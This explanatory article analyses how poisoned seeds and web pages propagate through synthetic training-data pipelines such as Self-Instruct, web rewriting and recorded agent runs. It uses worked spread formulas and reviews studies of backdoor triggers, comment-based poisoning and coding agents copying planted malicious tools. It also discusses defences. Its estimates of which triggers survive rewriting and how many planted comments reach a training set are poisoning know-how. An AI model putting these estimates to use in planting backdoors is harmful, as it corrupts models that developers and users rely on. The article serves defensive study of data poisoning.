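# Poisoned seed data in self-instruct style synthetic data pipelines

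## How a small seed set becomes a large training set

Synthetic training data is text that one language model writes and that developers then use to train another model, or to train the same one further. Much of it starts from a few *seeds* (tasks, prompts, examples or documents), which a developer gives to a *generator*, a model that writes new samples from them, thousands or even billions in all. In data poisoning, an older problem, an attacker plants material in a training set to change how the trained model behaves. An attacker can poison synthetic data by planting material among the seeds or in the text used to train the generator. A careful developer can read a few hundred seeds, but nobody reads a billion samples, and a model trained on those samples may then write the training data for its successor. Whether the poison becomes rarer or more common along the way depends a good deal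 on how the pipeline works.

### Self-Instruct, step by step

The best-known pipeline of this kind is the one that Wang, Kordi and colleagues introduced in *Self-Instruct* (2022). They wanted GPT-3, an OpenAI model that in its raw form mostly just continued text, to follow instructions, and they wanted to avoid paying people to write tens of thousands of examples. With their labmates at the University of Washington they wrote 175 tasks, each with one instruction and one worked instance (an input, where the task needs one, and an output). These tasks formed the starting pool for a loop:

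1. The program draws eight instructions from the pool: six from the human-written tasks and two that the model wrote in earlier rounds. It lists them as tasks 1 to 8 and asks GPT-3 to carry on from task 9. GPT-3 stops at task 16 at the latest, so one prompt yields at most seven new instructions.
2. GPT-3 decides whether each new instruction is a classification task, meaning one with a small set of possible answers. The prompt for this step contains 31 labelled instructions from the seed tasks.
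3. GPT-3 writes the instances. For most tasks it writes an input and then the output. For classification tasks it writes the label first and then an input to fit, because the other order gave lopsided data: asked for examples of grammar checking, GPT-3 mostly wrote grammatical sentences.
4. Filters discard part of the result. A new instruction enters the pool only if its ROUGE-L similarity to every instruction already there is below 0.7. ROUGE-L scores two texts from 0 to 1 by the longest sequence of words that they share in the same order. Simpler rules remove instructions that mention images or graphs, instructions of unsuitable length, and outputs that repeat the input.
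5. The accepted tasks join the pool, and the loop starts again.

The run ended with 52,445 instructions, about 300 per seed, and 82,439 instances. It cost around $600. Training GPT-3 on this data raised its score on unseen tasks from 6.8 to 39.9 out of 100. InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained with human annotations, scored 40.8.

The prompt in step 1 contains only instructions, without the seeds' inputs or outputs. The prompt in step 3 contains complete worked examples, but they come from a fixed set of seed tasks. A false claim in a seed's answer therefore cannot directly affect new instructions, and it can affect new answers only if that seed belongs to the fixed set. A claim in the wording of a seed instruction, however, can appear in many prompts, and one can calculate how far it spreads from a single seed.

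The filters remove near-copies, which stops a generator from repeating a poisoned instruction almost word for word, but none of them tests whether an answer is correct. In the Self-Instruct paper, one author checked 200 instructions with one instance each and found that 92% of the instructions described a valid task but only 58% of the outputs were correct. Filters that pass so many accidental errors would probably also pass a deliberate one if its wording was new.

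Recent papers still use parts of this recipe. *REFINE-AF* (2025) starts from the same 175 seeds, so an altered copy of that public file could reach projects that have nothing else in common. *SeRL* (2025), a method for reinforcement learning with little data, keeps the 0.7 similarity limit. *SeDi-Instruct* (2025) goes beyond returning generated tasks to the pool and replaces some of the seeds with them, choosing the replacements by analysing the training logs. So a machine-written copy of a poisoned seed could in principle become a seed itself.

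### Rewritten web pages and recorded agents

Another form of synthetic data uses whole web pages as seeds. The generator rewrites each page to make it cleaner or more instructive while keeping the same information, whereas Self-Instruct generates new content. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) had a small model of 1.7 billion parameters rewrite pages from a public web collection as maths problems, lists of questions and answers, tables and tutorials. This produced 1.35 billion samples, or 486 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They did not filter by topic, so the rewritten set covers the same subjects as the original pages. Because the generator is meant to preserve a page's information, it may also preserve false statements, though how often this happens would need to be tested.

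The chip maker NVIDIA has done this on a larger scale. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), its researchers applied five rewriting prompts to pages from 110 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and obtained 2.1 trillion new tokens. They also had a model write graduate-level science questions from millions of web documents. The model answered each question in a separate step, without the source document in its prompt. A planted claim could therefore affect the answer only if it appeared in the question or the model had already learned it.

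The remaining form records what an AI agent does. A developer gives a capable model a task and tools, such as a command line or a search engine, and saves the full sequence of its reasoning, actions and results. Another model then trains on this record, which researchers call a trajectory. The task is the seed, but much of the text comes from what the agent finds while working on it.

NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) documents a current pipeline that uses all three forms. NVIDIA pretrained the 550-billion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens, including questions and answers generated from seed examples in the training portions of many public datasets. Web text, some of it filtered and some synthetic, made up about 49% of the tokens in the first phase of pretraining and 38% in the second. For the later stages of training, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 worked through tasks in a live command-line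 environment, producing about 370,000 recorded conversations. NVIDIA's filters for its recordings of software repairs mainly check the agent's conduct: whether it submitted its work, ran tests, or got stuck in a loop.

Companies also reuse such data from one another. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a language model trained partly on an NVIDIA dataset. Qwen3 and DeepSeek models had expanded the dataset's science questions from seeds. They are the *upstream models*, since their outputs became training data for EngGPT2, the *downstream model*. *TrajLong* (2026) also reuses recordings of agents, drawing on an NVIDIA collection with 707,052 tool-calling conversations and 5,968 web-search conversations. The team that trains the downstream model may know very little about the original seeds.

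### Who can supply a seed

Public datasets are the most common source in these pipelines, and web pages are the largest. NVIDIA took issue statements for its coding agents from public collections of real GitHub issues, which are fault reports that software users and developers post. Its chat data starts from prompts in LMArena and WildChat, two open collections of what people typed to chatbots. The company also had agents answer questions with a web search service, so the people who wrote the pages the agents retrieved in effect contributed to the data. Other search data came from agents working offline on a stored set of 15 million web documents, so later changes to a page would not affect it.

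In at least one documented case, outside volunteers have also supplied seeds. InstructLab was an open-source project for improving language models with examples from its community. It used the method in *LAB* (Sudalairaj, Bhandwaldar and colleagues, 2024), in which people arrange tasks in a tree of topics and attach one to three examples to each new topic. A teacher model writes many more examples for that topic, then grades them on a three-point scale and discards answers it rates as wrong, irrelevant or unsafe. IBM's *Tuning pre-trained LLMs using InstructLab* compares contributing a skill to a pull request, the usual way for an outsider to propose a change to shared code. The software expands a selection of the contributed files into a larger synthetic set. Red Hat built the same process into a commercial product, and its *Creating skills and knowledge YAML files* calls for at least five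 seed examples per knowledge file, along with the contributor's name or username.

InstructLab therefore did turn strangers' examples into training data, though it is not a case of anyone poisoning them. It now belongs largely to the past. The project announced in September 2025 that it would split into separate components, and it has archived the repository that held the topic tree. Self-Instruct draws seeds at random from the whole pool, so one bad seed occasionally appears in prompts of every kind. InstructLab's method, LAB, draws only from the topic at hand. A bad example therefore appears only in prompts for its own topic, but it may be a third of the examples in those prompts, or all of them. The teacher model's grading provides some protection, but it is weakened because the same model generates the examples it grades.

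### Poison, payload and the rates

*Poison* is data that an attacker plants to change a trained model's behaviour, and the *payload* is the claim, instruction or behaviour the attacker wants the model to learn. Suppose an attacker wants chatbots to recommend an invented travel agency, Quillfeather Tours, and slips four tasks praising it into a public set of 200 seeds. The four tasks are the poison, and the recommendation is the payload.

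A developer now generates 10,000 samples, with eight randomly chosen seeds in each prompt. About 1,500 samples will come from prompts that contained at least one of the four poisoned seeds. The *copy probability* is the chance that a generator shown a poisoned seed puts the poison into a new sample. If 300 of those 1,500 samples recommend the agency, the copy probability is 20%. *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs* (Liang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) defines the *infection rate* as the proportion of the synthetic data that contains the attacker's content, which here is 300 of 10,000 samples, or 3%.

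Next the developer runs a filter, which removes 2,000 samples, 60 of them poisoned. The *survival rate*, the share of poisoned items still poisoned after one stage of processing, is 240 out of 300, or 80%. The infection rate is still 3%, or 240 out of the remaining 8,000, because the filter removed 20% of both the poisoned and the clean samples.

After training a new model on the 8,000 samples, the developer asks it 500 questions about holidays. It recommends Quillfeather Tours in 150 answers, an *attack success rate* of 30%. This rate describes the model, whereas the infection rate describes the dataset, so the two are not interchangeable.

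To make the attack harder to notice, the attacker might plant examples in which the recommendation appears only when the user mentions Lisbon. The planted behaviour is then a *backdoor* and Lisbon is its *trigger*. A trigger can be a topic, as here, or an odd string of characters that ordinary users would never type. The model will behave normally on test questions that leave out the trigger, so evaluators have to measure the attack success rate on prompts that include it.

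### Three points of entry

In the travel example, the attacker poisoned a seed task. The generator was uncompromised, so the poison affected its output only through prompts that included that seed. Removing the seed stops new copies unless the pipeline has already added some back to the pool, as Self-Instruct does.

Poisoning a source document takes less access. The attacker publishes or edits a page and waits for a developer to collect it for rewriting, or for an agent to open it during a recorded task. Each page is normally used only for its own rewrites, so the payload can't spread through a shared pool to samples on other topics. But the generator is told to keep the page's content, which makes the payload more likely to survive, and there are too many pages for people to review.

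A generator that learned from poisoned data can produce poisoned examples even when every seed is clean. Liang and colleagues study a case in which one developer trains a model on a corpus that contains poison. Another developer (possibly the same company) prompts that model with questions from public datasets, real users or paid writers, and trains a new model on the answers. Inspecting the seeds would find nothing, because the payload is in the generator's weights. But the attacker doesn't control the questions, so the payload gets into the answers only if a question happens to draw it out.

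### Share and count

How much poison a dataset contains is an ambiguous question. It can mean the share of poisoned items or their absolute number, and synthetic data can push the two in opposite directions. Developers often rewrite each page several times and train on the rewrites together with the originals, as in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026). Let *D* be the number of original pages, *p* the poisoned fraction of them, *G* the number of rewrites per page, and *s* the fraction of rewrites of poisoned pages that keep the payload. If rewrites of clean pages stay clean, and each original and each rewrite appears once, then:

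- poisoned items = *pD*(1 + *Gs*)
- poisoned share = *p*(1 + *Gs*) / (1 + *G*)

Rewriting seed pages increases the number of poisoned items if any rewrite keeps the payload, but lowers their share of the set if any rewrite loses it. For example, suppose 10 of 1,000 pages are poisoned, each page is rewritten four times, and half of the rewrites of poisoned pages keep the payload. With the original pages included, the final set has 5,000 items, 30 of them poisoned. The number of poisoned items has tripled, while their share has dropped from 1% to 0.6%.

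Filtering can lower the number of poisoned items while raising their share of the dataset. If a quality filter cuts the 5,000 items to 2,000 but keeps 20 of the 30 poisoned ones because the attacker's pages were well written, their number falls by a third and their share rises from 0.6% back to 1%.

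## A poisoned seed task in Self-Instruct, worked through with numbers

Suppose an attacker alters one of the 175 seed tasks in Self-Instruct so that its instruction asks for a holiday plan built around Quillfeather Tours, the invented travel agency. Any new task that promotes the agency counts as poisoned. The calculation below estimates how many such tasks end up in the finished set. It is a simple illustration, not a published result, and its most important input, the copy probability, is a guess.

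### From one seed to hundreds of samples

Each prompt contains eight examples, six drawn at random from the 175 seeds and two machine-written, so the poisoned seed appears in 6/175 of the prompts, or 3.4%. Each prompt yields at most seven new instructions, so a run that ends with 52,000 needs at least 7,400 prompts, and about 250 of them contain the poisoned seed.

Let *c* be the copy probability for each poisoned example in a prompt, counting only new tasks that pass the filters. Let *g* be the poisoned share of the machine-written tasks. An average prompt contains 6/175 poisoned human-written tasks and 2*g* poisoned machine-written ones, and each of them has a chance *c* of passing on the payload. Once the share has settled, the poisoned share of new tasks equals the poisoned share of the tasks already in the pool:

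- *g* = *c*(6/175 + 2*g*)

Solving for *g* gives

- *g* = 0.0343*c* / (1 − 2*c*), as long as *c* is below one half.

If *c* is 0.1, the top of the fraction is 0.00343 and the bottom is 0.8, so *g* is about 0.43%, or some 220 poisoned tasks out of 52,000. About four-fifths of them come from prompts that contained the seed, and the rest come from prompts that contained an earlier poisoned output. The poisoned share has fallen from 0.57% (one seed in 175), but the count has risen from one to about 220. *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection* (Yan, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) found that 52 poisoned examples in a set of this size were enough to raise a model's negative replies on one topic from 0% to 40%.

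If *c* is 0.3, the same formula gives 2.6%, or about 1,340 tasks. Tripling the copy probability multiplies the number of poisoned tasks by six, because copies of copies now make up 60% of them.

The break-even point between these two cases is *c* = 1/8, where the poisoned share of the machine-written tasks equals that of the original seeds, 0.57%. Each prompt contains eight examples. If every new task took its content from just one of them, with equal chances, the generator would copy each example one time in eight and the pool would keep the make-up of the seed set. The poisoned share grows only if the generator copies poisoned examples more often than that.

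### Why growth feeds on itself above one half

The term 2*g* in the equation stands for poisoned tasks that the generator wrote earlier and that now appear in its prompts as examples. If 10% of the machine-written tasks are poisoned, a prompt contains 0.2 of them on average. With *c* at 0.5, these examples alone make 10% of the new tasks poisoned, which holds the share steady even without the original seed. With *c* at 0.6, they make 12% of the new tasks poisoned, so later prompts contain more poisoned examples and the share keeps rising, even if the seed is then deleted.

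The formula breaks down at *c* = 0.5, where it divides by zero, and gives a negative share above that. It fails because it counts a new task twice if two poisoned examples both pass on the payload. This error is negligible when poison is rare but becomes large as poison becomes common. Correcting for the overlap gives a long-run share of about 23% at *c* = 0.5 and 60% at *c* = 0.6. The share grows slowly, so a run with *c* = 0.6 would be only about 40% poisoned when it reached 52,000 tasks.

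The threshold depends only on how many machine-written examples each prompt contains. It is one half with two such examples and would be one quarter with four. A pipeline that drew all eight examples from the whole pool, where machine-written tasks soon outnumber the seeds, would have a threshold of about one eighth. The number of poisoned seeds does not change the threshold, but below it, two poisoned seeds produce about twice as much poison as one.

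### What the assumptions change

The formula treats every copy as an independent event. The roughly seven tasks from one prompt would probably resemble each other, so the generator might promote the agency in most of them or in none. That would leave the average of 220 unchanged but make individual runs vary more. The formula also uses the same *c* for the seed and its copies. A copy may have lost part of the payload, which would make further copying less likely, or it may state the payload in a style that the generator continues more readily.

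Small *g* is a safe assumption in the two main examples. At *c* = 0.3, the correction for overlap lowers the share only from 2.57% to 2.52%.

Finally, the formula assumes a large pool. Each machine-written task appears in one prompt in five when the pool has ten of them, but in only one in 26,000 by the end of the run. A poisoned task therefore has far more influence if it enters early, and chance in the first few rounds can push the share well above or below the formula's prediction. Each time the pool becomes ten times larger, the gap between the actual and predicted shares shrinks by about 84% if *c* is 0.1, but by only 60% if *c* is 0.3. If *c* is close to the threshold, a run of 52,000 tasks may end before the share has settled.

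The calculation also depends on whether the payload is in the seed's instruction, as assumed so far, or in its answer. A seed among the fixed worked examples for writing answers appears in every prompt of its type instead of 3.4% of them. Wang and colleagues generated 40,861 non-classification instructions. If the poisoned seed were among the worked examples for those, a copy probability of 0.5% would produce about 200 poisoned answers. The probability might well be that low or lower, since a travel agency has little relevance to an answer about, say, sorting a list.

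### What a developer can change

The similarity filter works by lowering *c*. Suppose GPT-3 copies the payload 30% of the time, and the filter discards two-thirds of the poisoned tasks but none of the clean ones. The copy probability after filtering is then 0.1, and the number of poisoned tasks falls from about 1,340 to 220. The total falls by five-sixths, rather than two-thirds, because each discarded copy would have led to others. But if the filter discards clean tasks at the same rate as poisoned ones, *c* stays at 0.3 and the number of poisoned tasks doesn't fall.

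The number of poisoned tasks the filter catches depends on their wording. The average generated instruction is 16 words long. To reach the limit of 0.7, an instruction of that length must share at least 12 words, in the same order, with an existing instruction of equal length. The name Quillfeather Tours supplies only two of those words. A new task could mention the agency in a request for a packing list, a poem or a budget and stay far below the limit. The filter would be more effective against a long payload, such as a fixed paragraph of instructions, because any task that repeated it would resemble the seed.

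Using fewer machine-written examples weakens the feedback. The table shows how many of 52,000 tasks would be poisoned if each prompt still had six human-written examples but only zero, one or two machine-written ones.

| Copy probability | No machine-written examples | One | Two, as in Self-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 180 (0.34%) | 200 (0.38%) | 220 (0.43%) |
| 0.2 | 360 (0.69%) | 450 (0.86%) | 590 (1.14%) |
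| 0.3 | 530 (1.03%) | 760 (1.47%) | 1,340 (2.57%) |
| 0.4 | 710 (1.37%) | 1,190 (2.29%) | 3,570 (6.86%) |

The change makes little difference when *c* is low but a large one when *c* is high. Replacing the two machine-written examples with two more human-written ones is less clearly an improvement. If *c* is below one eighth, the seeds are a more poisoned source than the machine-written tasks, so the swap slightly increases the poison. At *c* = 0.1, it gives about 240 poisoned tasks instead of 220. The swap also removes examples that Wang and colleagues included to make the new tasks more diverse.

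Some pipelines never feed synthetic items back into the prompts. In *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way* (2024), the generator writes one synthetic item for each item in the original dataset, and each prompt contains three examples drawn at random from that dataset. If a small fraction *p* of the original items is poisoned, the poisoned share of the synthetic items is about 3*pc*. This share can exceed *p* only if *c* is above one third, and it cannot grow during the run. The paper also tests prompts that reuse the same three examples throughout. If one of those were poisoned, it would appear in every prompt, and the poisoned share would equal *c*, or 10% at a copy probability of 0.1.

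The most effective step is to read the seeds before the run begins. One person can read 175 short tasks in an afternoon, and removing the poisoned one reduces the expected number of copies from 220 to zero. If *c* is 0.3 and the developer deletes the bad seed halfway through, the run still ends with about 1,000 poisoned tasks instead of 1,340, because the existing copies keep producing new ones. A developer who finds the seed late also needs to search the whole pool.

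Review is especially worthwhile for seeds that many projects share. *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023) and REFINE-AF (2025) both take their seeds from the same public file of 175 tasks as the original Self-Instruct work. Comparing a downloaded file with a trusted copy would reveal any later tampering, but not a seed that was bad from the start. A human reader might miss that seed too, because somebody who has never heard of Quillfeather Tours has no particular reason to object to a task that mentions it.

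Larger seed sets need automatic screening, which makes mistakes. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid Poison*, tested a screen for a pipeline that expands each seed into about three training samples. It missed 10.3% of the poisoned seeds and flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. At those rates, screening 175 seeds would produce about seven false alarms and leave a one-in-ten chance of missing the poisoned seed. The average number of poisoned tasks at *c* = 0.1 would drop from 220 to about 23, because about nine runs in ten would contain no poison from that seed and the rest would contain all 220 poisoned tasks.

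### How often generators copy what they see

No published experiment appears to have measured *c* directly, by putting a poisoned seed into a Self-Instruct loop and counting the poisoned tasks that come out. The available evidence concerns harmless copying or other kinds of pipeline.

Generators imitate their examples. In *Large Language Models are Few-Shot Training Example Generators* (2023), a model wrote examples of logical fallacies from prompts with one, two or five samples. With two or five, the new text tended to resemble one sample in particular and repeat its form. But Wang and colleagues compared each generated instruction with the most similar of the 175 seeds and found that many had little overlap. Neither result gives a value for *c*, because the amount of wording a new task shares with a poisoned seed doesn't determine whether it recommends the agency.

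Other forms of synthetic data give very different rates. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) finds that about two-thirds of planted claims survive when a model rewrites the text containing them, but that model is told to preserve the content, whereas a Self-Instruct generator is told to write something new. Liang and colleagues found an infection rate below 0.1% when the poison was in the generator's training data and the attacker had no control over the prompts. A poisoned seed instead puts the payload directly in the generator's prompt.

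The closest measurement comes from *EVOMAL* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026), which studied coding agents that write small programs as tools and keep them in a library. For each task, the agent sees the five stored tools whose descriptions best match the task, writes a new tool and adds it to the library. The researchers started with 232 ordinary tools and planted eight that contained malicious code, together with material designed to encourage copying. They then gave six models 153 tasks based on real software faults.

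At least one planted tool appeared among the five in 78.4% of the tasks. In 26% to 53% of those tasks, depending on the model, the agents copied the planted material into their own new tool. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of all tasks that added a new malicious tool to the library, 20% to 42%. By the end, the libraries contained 4.9 to 9.0 times as many malicious tools as the researchers had planted.

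Copying was more frequent when the planted tools suited the task. Wu and colleagues rewrote the tools' descriptions to match particular kinds of work, such as reading configuration files, and reported copying rates of 50% to 67%. One model produced a malicious tool in 13 of 15 tasks of one kind, though 15 tasks are too few to estimate the rate precisely.

In the Self-Instruct formula, a copy probability of 26% would mean about 960 poisoned tasks, and 53% would be past the threshold. There are several reasons to expect lower values in Self-Instruct:

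- The planted tools came with material intended to make agents copy them. When Wu and colleagues removed it and left only the malicious code, the share of tasks in which DeepSeek-V4-Pro produced a malicious tool fell from 41.8% to 11.1%. Since the planted tools came up in 78.4% of tasks, that corresponds to a copy rate of about 14%.
- The agents saw tools that a search had matched to their task, while Self-Instruct picks its examples at random. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, copying rose from 36% for the weakest matches to 71% for much closer ones. On tasks that had less to do with the planted tools, its average fell from 53% to 30%.
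- Programmers routinely reuse code, and an agent has good reason to keep the parts of a working tool that look necessary. Self-Instruct asks for a different task and rejects those that are too similar to earlier ones.
- The published rates are per prompt, and a prompt could include more than one planted tool. The rate per poisoned example, which is what *c* means, would be somewhat lower.

For an ordinary poisoned seed, 14% is probably the most useful of these figures. It would give about 350 poisoned tasks in 52,000, a slightly larger share than in the original seeds. But it comes from a single model and from code. In a related control, with neither the malicious code nor the encouragement to copy, the same model reproduced harmless helper code in 13.7% of tasks. This model may copy what it is shown at about this rate, whatever the content.

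### Another threshold, and how well it predicted

Wu and colleagues also worked out a threshold for their agents, which they could test. They multiplied the copy rate by the average number of tasks per round in which an infected tool comes up, and by the share of new tools that stay in the library. The product is the number of new infected tools that each existing one should produce, like the reproduction number of a disease. If it is above one, the infection should spread by itself. The equivalent quantity in Self-Instruct is 2*c*.

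To test whether the infection could sustain itself, the researchers deleted the planted tools after the first round and ran five more, replacing half of the library each time. The infection grew in only two of the six models, although the formula gave values between 1.3 and 7.3, which predicted growth in all of them. In Qwen3-Coder-Next, the share of tasks that produced a malicious tool rose to 68%, nearly double its starting value, and in Gemma 4 it rose slightly. The share stayed about level in one model, halved in another and almost vanished in the remaining two. The researchers estimated that the formula overstated growth about tenfold.

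DeepSeek-V4-Pro was one of the two models in which the infection almost vanished, although it had copied most readily at the start. Its malicious tools were so specific to their original tasks that they never came up again in 765 later opportunities. Qwen3-Coder-Next wrote more general tools, which kept matching new tasks.

This failure would not occur in Self-Instruct, where every machine-written task has the same chance of being drawn for a prompt. But the similarity filter could have a comparable effect. Each new task must differ from those already in the pool, so as poisoned tasks accumulate, the generator would gradually run out of acceptable ways to promote the same agency, and the copy probability would fall. The simple formula therefore probably overstates the spread near and above the threshold, and is more reliable when *c* is around 0.1.

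However, in three of the four models whose infected tools came up again, the agents copied those tools 1.3 to 1.4 times as often as the planted originals. If GPT-3 likewise copied a poisoned seed with probability 0.3 but its own poisoned tasks with probability 0.42, the predicted share would rise from 2.6% to 6.4%.

Wu and colleagues proposed two defences that would also make sense for Self-Instruct. The first keeps tools written by the agent out of the searchable library until a curator approves them. They supported it with a mathematical proof rather than an experiment. In Self-Instruct, somebody would have to read each machine-written task before it could be used as an example, which would remove the feedback but not the direct copies of a bad seed. The second, which they tested, instructs the agent to distrust and leave out the kind of material that encouraged copying. In the main tests,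 it reduced the share of tasks that produced a malicious tool to 1.8% or less, with no significant loss in completed work. The instruction had to be specific, since DeepSeek-V4-Pro still produced a malicious tool in about 30% of tasks when given only a general warning to be careful. A developer who does not know what the payload looks like could give the generator only a general warning.

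## Poisoned web pages that a model rewrites into training text

The copy probability in Self-Instruct is still a guess, but Victoria Graf and colleagues measured the equivalent for rewritten web pages in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They followed planted comments through the steps that turn a web crawl into a training set, and then through a model that rewrites the text. Their attacker can post comments on other people's pages, but owns no websites and has no access to the developer's data.

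### From a comment box to the training set

Graf and colleagues call their method HalfLife. It estimates the chance that a comment passes each of three stages, given that it passed the ones before, and multiplies the results:

- The page accepts comments: 3.4%. The researchers looked for signs of commenting software on 181,857 pages from a late 2025 release of Common Crawl.
- The comment is still there after text extraction: 71.9%. In this step, a program turns the page's code into plain text and discards menus and other clutter.
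- The page passes the developer's filters: 5.5%. Simple rules about length, repetition and symbols let through 28.8% of the pages. Language checks passed 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier passed 47.1% of the rest.

The product is about 0.13%, although the paper's introduction gives 0.15%. Most of the losses have little to do with the poison. Pages with ordinary comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, which was not significantly different from the rate for pages with planted comments. The researchers also had GPT-4.1 reword planted comments over several rounds, with feedback on which ones had failed, but survival did not significantly improve. The filters evaluate whole pages, and a short comment has little effect on the result.

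The 0.13% figure is the chance of success on a page picked at random from the crawl. An attacker can see which pages have a comment form, and on those the chance is 71.9% of 5.5%, or 4%. Earlier researchers planted a backdoor with 250 poisoned documents. Getting that many into the training set would take about 6,300 comments on pages with a comment form, compared with 190,000 attempts on random pages.

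These estimates come from a simulation, which Graf and colleagues used to avoid harming real websites. They replaced existing comments in archived pages with planted questions and answers, averaging 37.5 words, and ran the edited pages through the extraction and filtering software. They also posted test comments on private installations of WordPress, the most common commenting platform, and confirmed that the text remained after extraction. The simulation leaves out moderators, spam filters and other protections, so 3.4% is probably too high. In a separate count of 372,883 pages with comments, only 23% let visitors post without an account. An attacker limited to those pages would have an overall chance of about 0.03%.

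Using the same method, the researchers got a very different result for online advertisements, which also put outsiders' text on other people's pages. They found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl's stored pages, because the adverts load only when a browser runs the page's scripts.

Real crawls also provide some evidence that pages from hostile websites can reach training sets. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied tools that website owners use against AI crawlers. Some trap a crawler in an endless maze of machine-generated pages, and one serves text and code with deliberate errors. In the first half of 2026, Common Crawl stored 564 distinct documents from three sites running such tools. The researchers also searched part of FineWeb, a public training set, for 36 maze pages that Common Crawl had captured in 2025. They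 found one, which contains gibberish rather than a payload.

Zhang and colleagues also found that a page's chance of surviving filtering depends heavily on the pipeline. They ran the deliberately faulty text through reproductions of three public pipelines, which kept 0.1%, 13.0% and 50.8% of it. None of the three removed text because of its errors. The 5.5% in the HalfLife estimate comes only from the pipeline behind the open training set Dolma 3, so the chance of inclusion elsewhere could be much higher or lower.

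### What survives a rewrite

To test rewriting, Graf and colleagues planted poison in pages that had already passed every filter. They split each page into paragraphs of at most 225 words and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, paraphrase each paragraph separately in the style of Wikipedia. They tried four kinds of poison. One was a claim that a company or product is better than a rival. The other three were backdoors, each triggered by a short, meaningless string, and were meant to make a model answer harmful requests (a jailbreak), reply with nonsense, or repeat its instructions.

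| Planted text | Documents | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|
| Comparative claim | 300 | 65.3% |
| Jailbreak: harmful answer | 300 | 70.0% |
| Jailbreak: trigger | 300 | 6.7% |
| Trigger with random characters | 257 | 1.2% |
| Trigger with word-for-word repetition | 310 | 1.0% |

The two lowest rates represent about three documents each, so the difference between them is not meaningful. The gap between claims and triggers is far too large to be due to chance.

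A claim can survive paraphrasing. If a comment calls Quillfeather Tours more reliable than its rivals, a paraphrase may call it more dependable than its competitors, and a model trained on either version learns the same thing. Random characters have no synonyms, so GPT-4o-mini could preserve them only by copying them exactly, which conflicts with an instruction to write polished English. A good editor also cuts word-for-word repetition. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026), which trains a model to rewrite web text, describes rephrasing as preserving the meaning while polishing the wording and removing web-scraping noise, which a meaningless trigger closely resembles.

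Rewriting also removed about a third of the claims. The paper does not explain why, but an encyclopaedia's neutral tone may make it hard to praise one company over another. Many of the surviving claims changed form. The attacker had written them as questions and answers, and only 34.3% of the documents kept both the claim and that format.

A model learns a backdoor by seeing the trigger and payload together, so both must survive in the same sample. Graf and colleagues report the two survival rates for the jailbreak separately. Both parts can have survived together in at most 6.7% of documents, or about 4.7% if the losses were independent. In at least 63% of documents, the harmful answer remained but its trigger was gone. A model can't learn the backdoor from those samples, but it may still learn to answer harmful requests from anyone. Evaluators would be more likely to notice that behaviour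 because it wouldn't need a trigger.

The test did not include triggers that have a meaning, and the result might be quite different for them. If the trigger is Lisbon, for example, a faithful paraphrase of a paragraph about holidays there would probably keep both the city and the recommendation of Quillfeather Tours.

### Combining the stages

Suppose an attacker tries to comment on every page in a crawl of one million. About 34,000 pages accept the comment, 24,400 still contain it after text extraction, and 1,340 pass the filters. If the developer then replaces each page with one rewrite, about 880 rewrites (0.088% of the original million) still contain a comparative claim. For the jailbreak, at most 90 (0.009%) contain both trigger and payload, and for the random characters, about 16 do.

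This calculation assumes that every kind of poison passes the earlier stages equally often. The researchers measured those stages only for questions and answers, and a filter that counts symbols might well remove pages with hundreds of random characters more often.

Rewriting a poisoned page several times multiplies the number of poisoned items it produces, as in the earlier example with a survival rate of one half. The table shows the average number of poisoned items per poisoned page, calculated from the measured rates for claims (65.3%) and jailbreak triggers (6.7%).

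| Rewrites per page | Claims, original kept | Claims, original discarded | Triggers, original kept | Triggers, original discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 3.6 | 2.6 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| 15 | 10.8 | 9.8 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

If the developer keeps the originals and adds four rewrites of each page, the 1,340 poisoned pages become about 4,800 items containing the claim, but the share of the dataset containing it falls to 72% of what it was. If the developer discards the originals, two rewrites per page are enough to increase the number of items with the claim, but it takes 15 to keep the number with the trigger from falling.

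These averages hold whether or not the rewrites of a page are independent, but the spread across pages depends on independence. If the rewrites are independent, all four omit the claim for only 1.4% of poisoned pages and omit the trigger for 76%. In practice, a model that drops a comment once will probably drop it again when rewriting the same page, so more pages would lose their claims entirely and others would keep them in every version.

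A model can also train on a different number of copies than the dataset contains. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* mixed a stream of original pages with a second stream that contained the rewrites and the same originals. A trigger in an original page could therefore reach the model more often than the table suggests.

### Other ways of rewriting

The test used one rewriting model, one prompt style and one pass. It covered only text for the model to paraphrase, not pages containing instructions for the generator. Studies of other methods mostly measure how well harmless content survives, but they give some idea of what to expect.

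A rewriting model trained to be faithful would probably preserve more claims. In *RePro*, Yu and Xiong (2025) trained small models with rewards for good writing and for keeping a page's meaning, structure and length. In a sample of 30,000 texts, the rewrites supported 95% of the key points in the originals. They left out up to 92% fewer key points than rewrites by models that were only prompted, including rewrites made with the method Graf and colleagues copied. However, a stray comment may not count as a key point. The trained model's most common change was paraphrasing, and its second most common was removing material it treated as irrelevant, such as advertisements.

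Facts that fit the surrounding text also survive rewriting well. In *SemTrace*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had a model include 12 chosen facts about a research paper in a review of it. A detector could recognise about 10.8 of them in the original review and 9.1 to 9.5 (84% to 88% as many) after a paraphrase meant to preserve meaning. These facts were true and relevant, so a model was probably less likely to drop them than a travel agency advert placed under a recipe.

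Another common method is to turn pages into questions and answers, but apparently nobody has published a test of how well poison survives it. For *K2-V2* (2025), a language model with openly documented training data, a generator wrote several question-and-answer pairs about each web document. The developers had another model check pairs from 8,000 documents, and on average it found more than 95% fully supported by the source. A false claim would pass that check if the generator copied it accurately. The check also does not measure how often a generator would ask about a planted comment.

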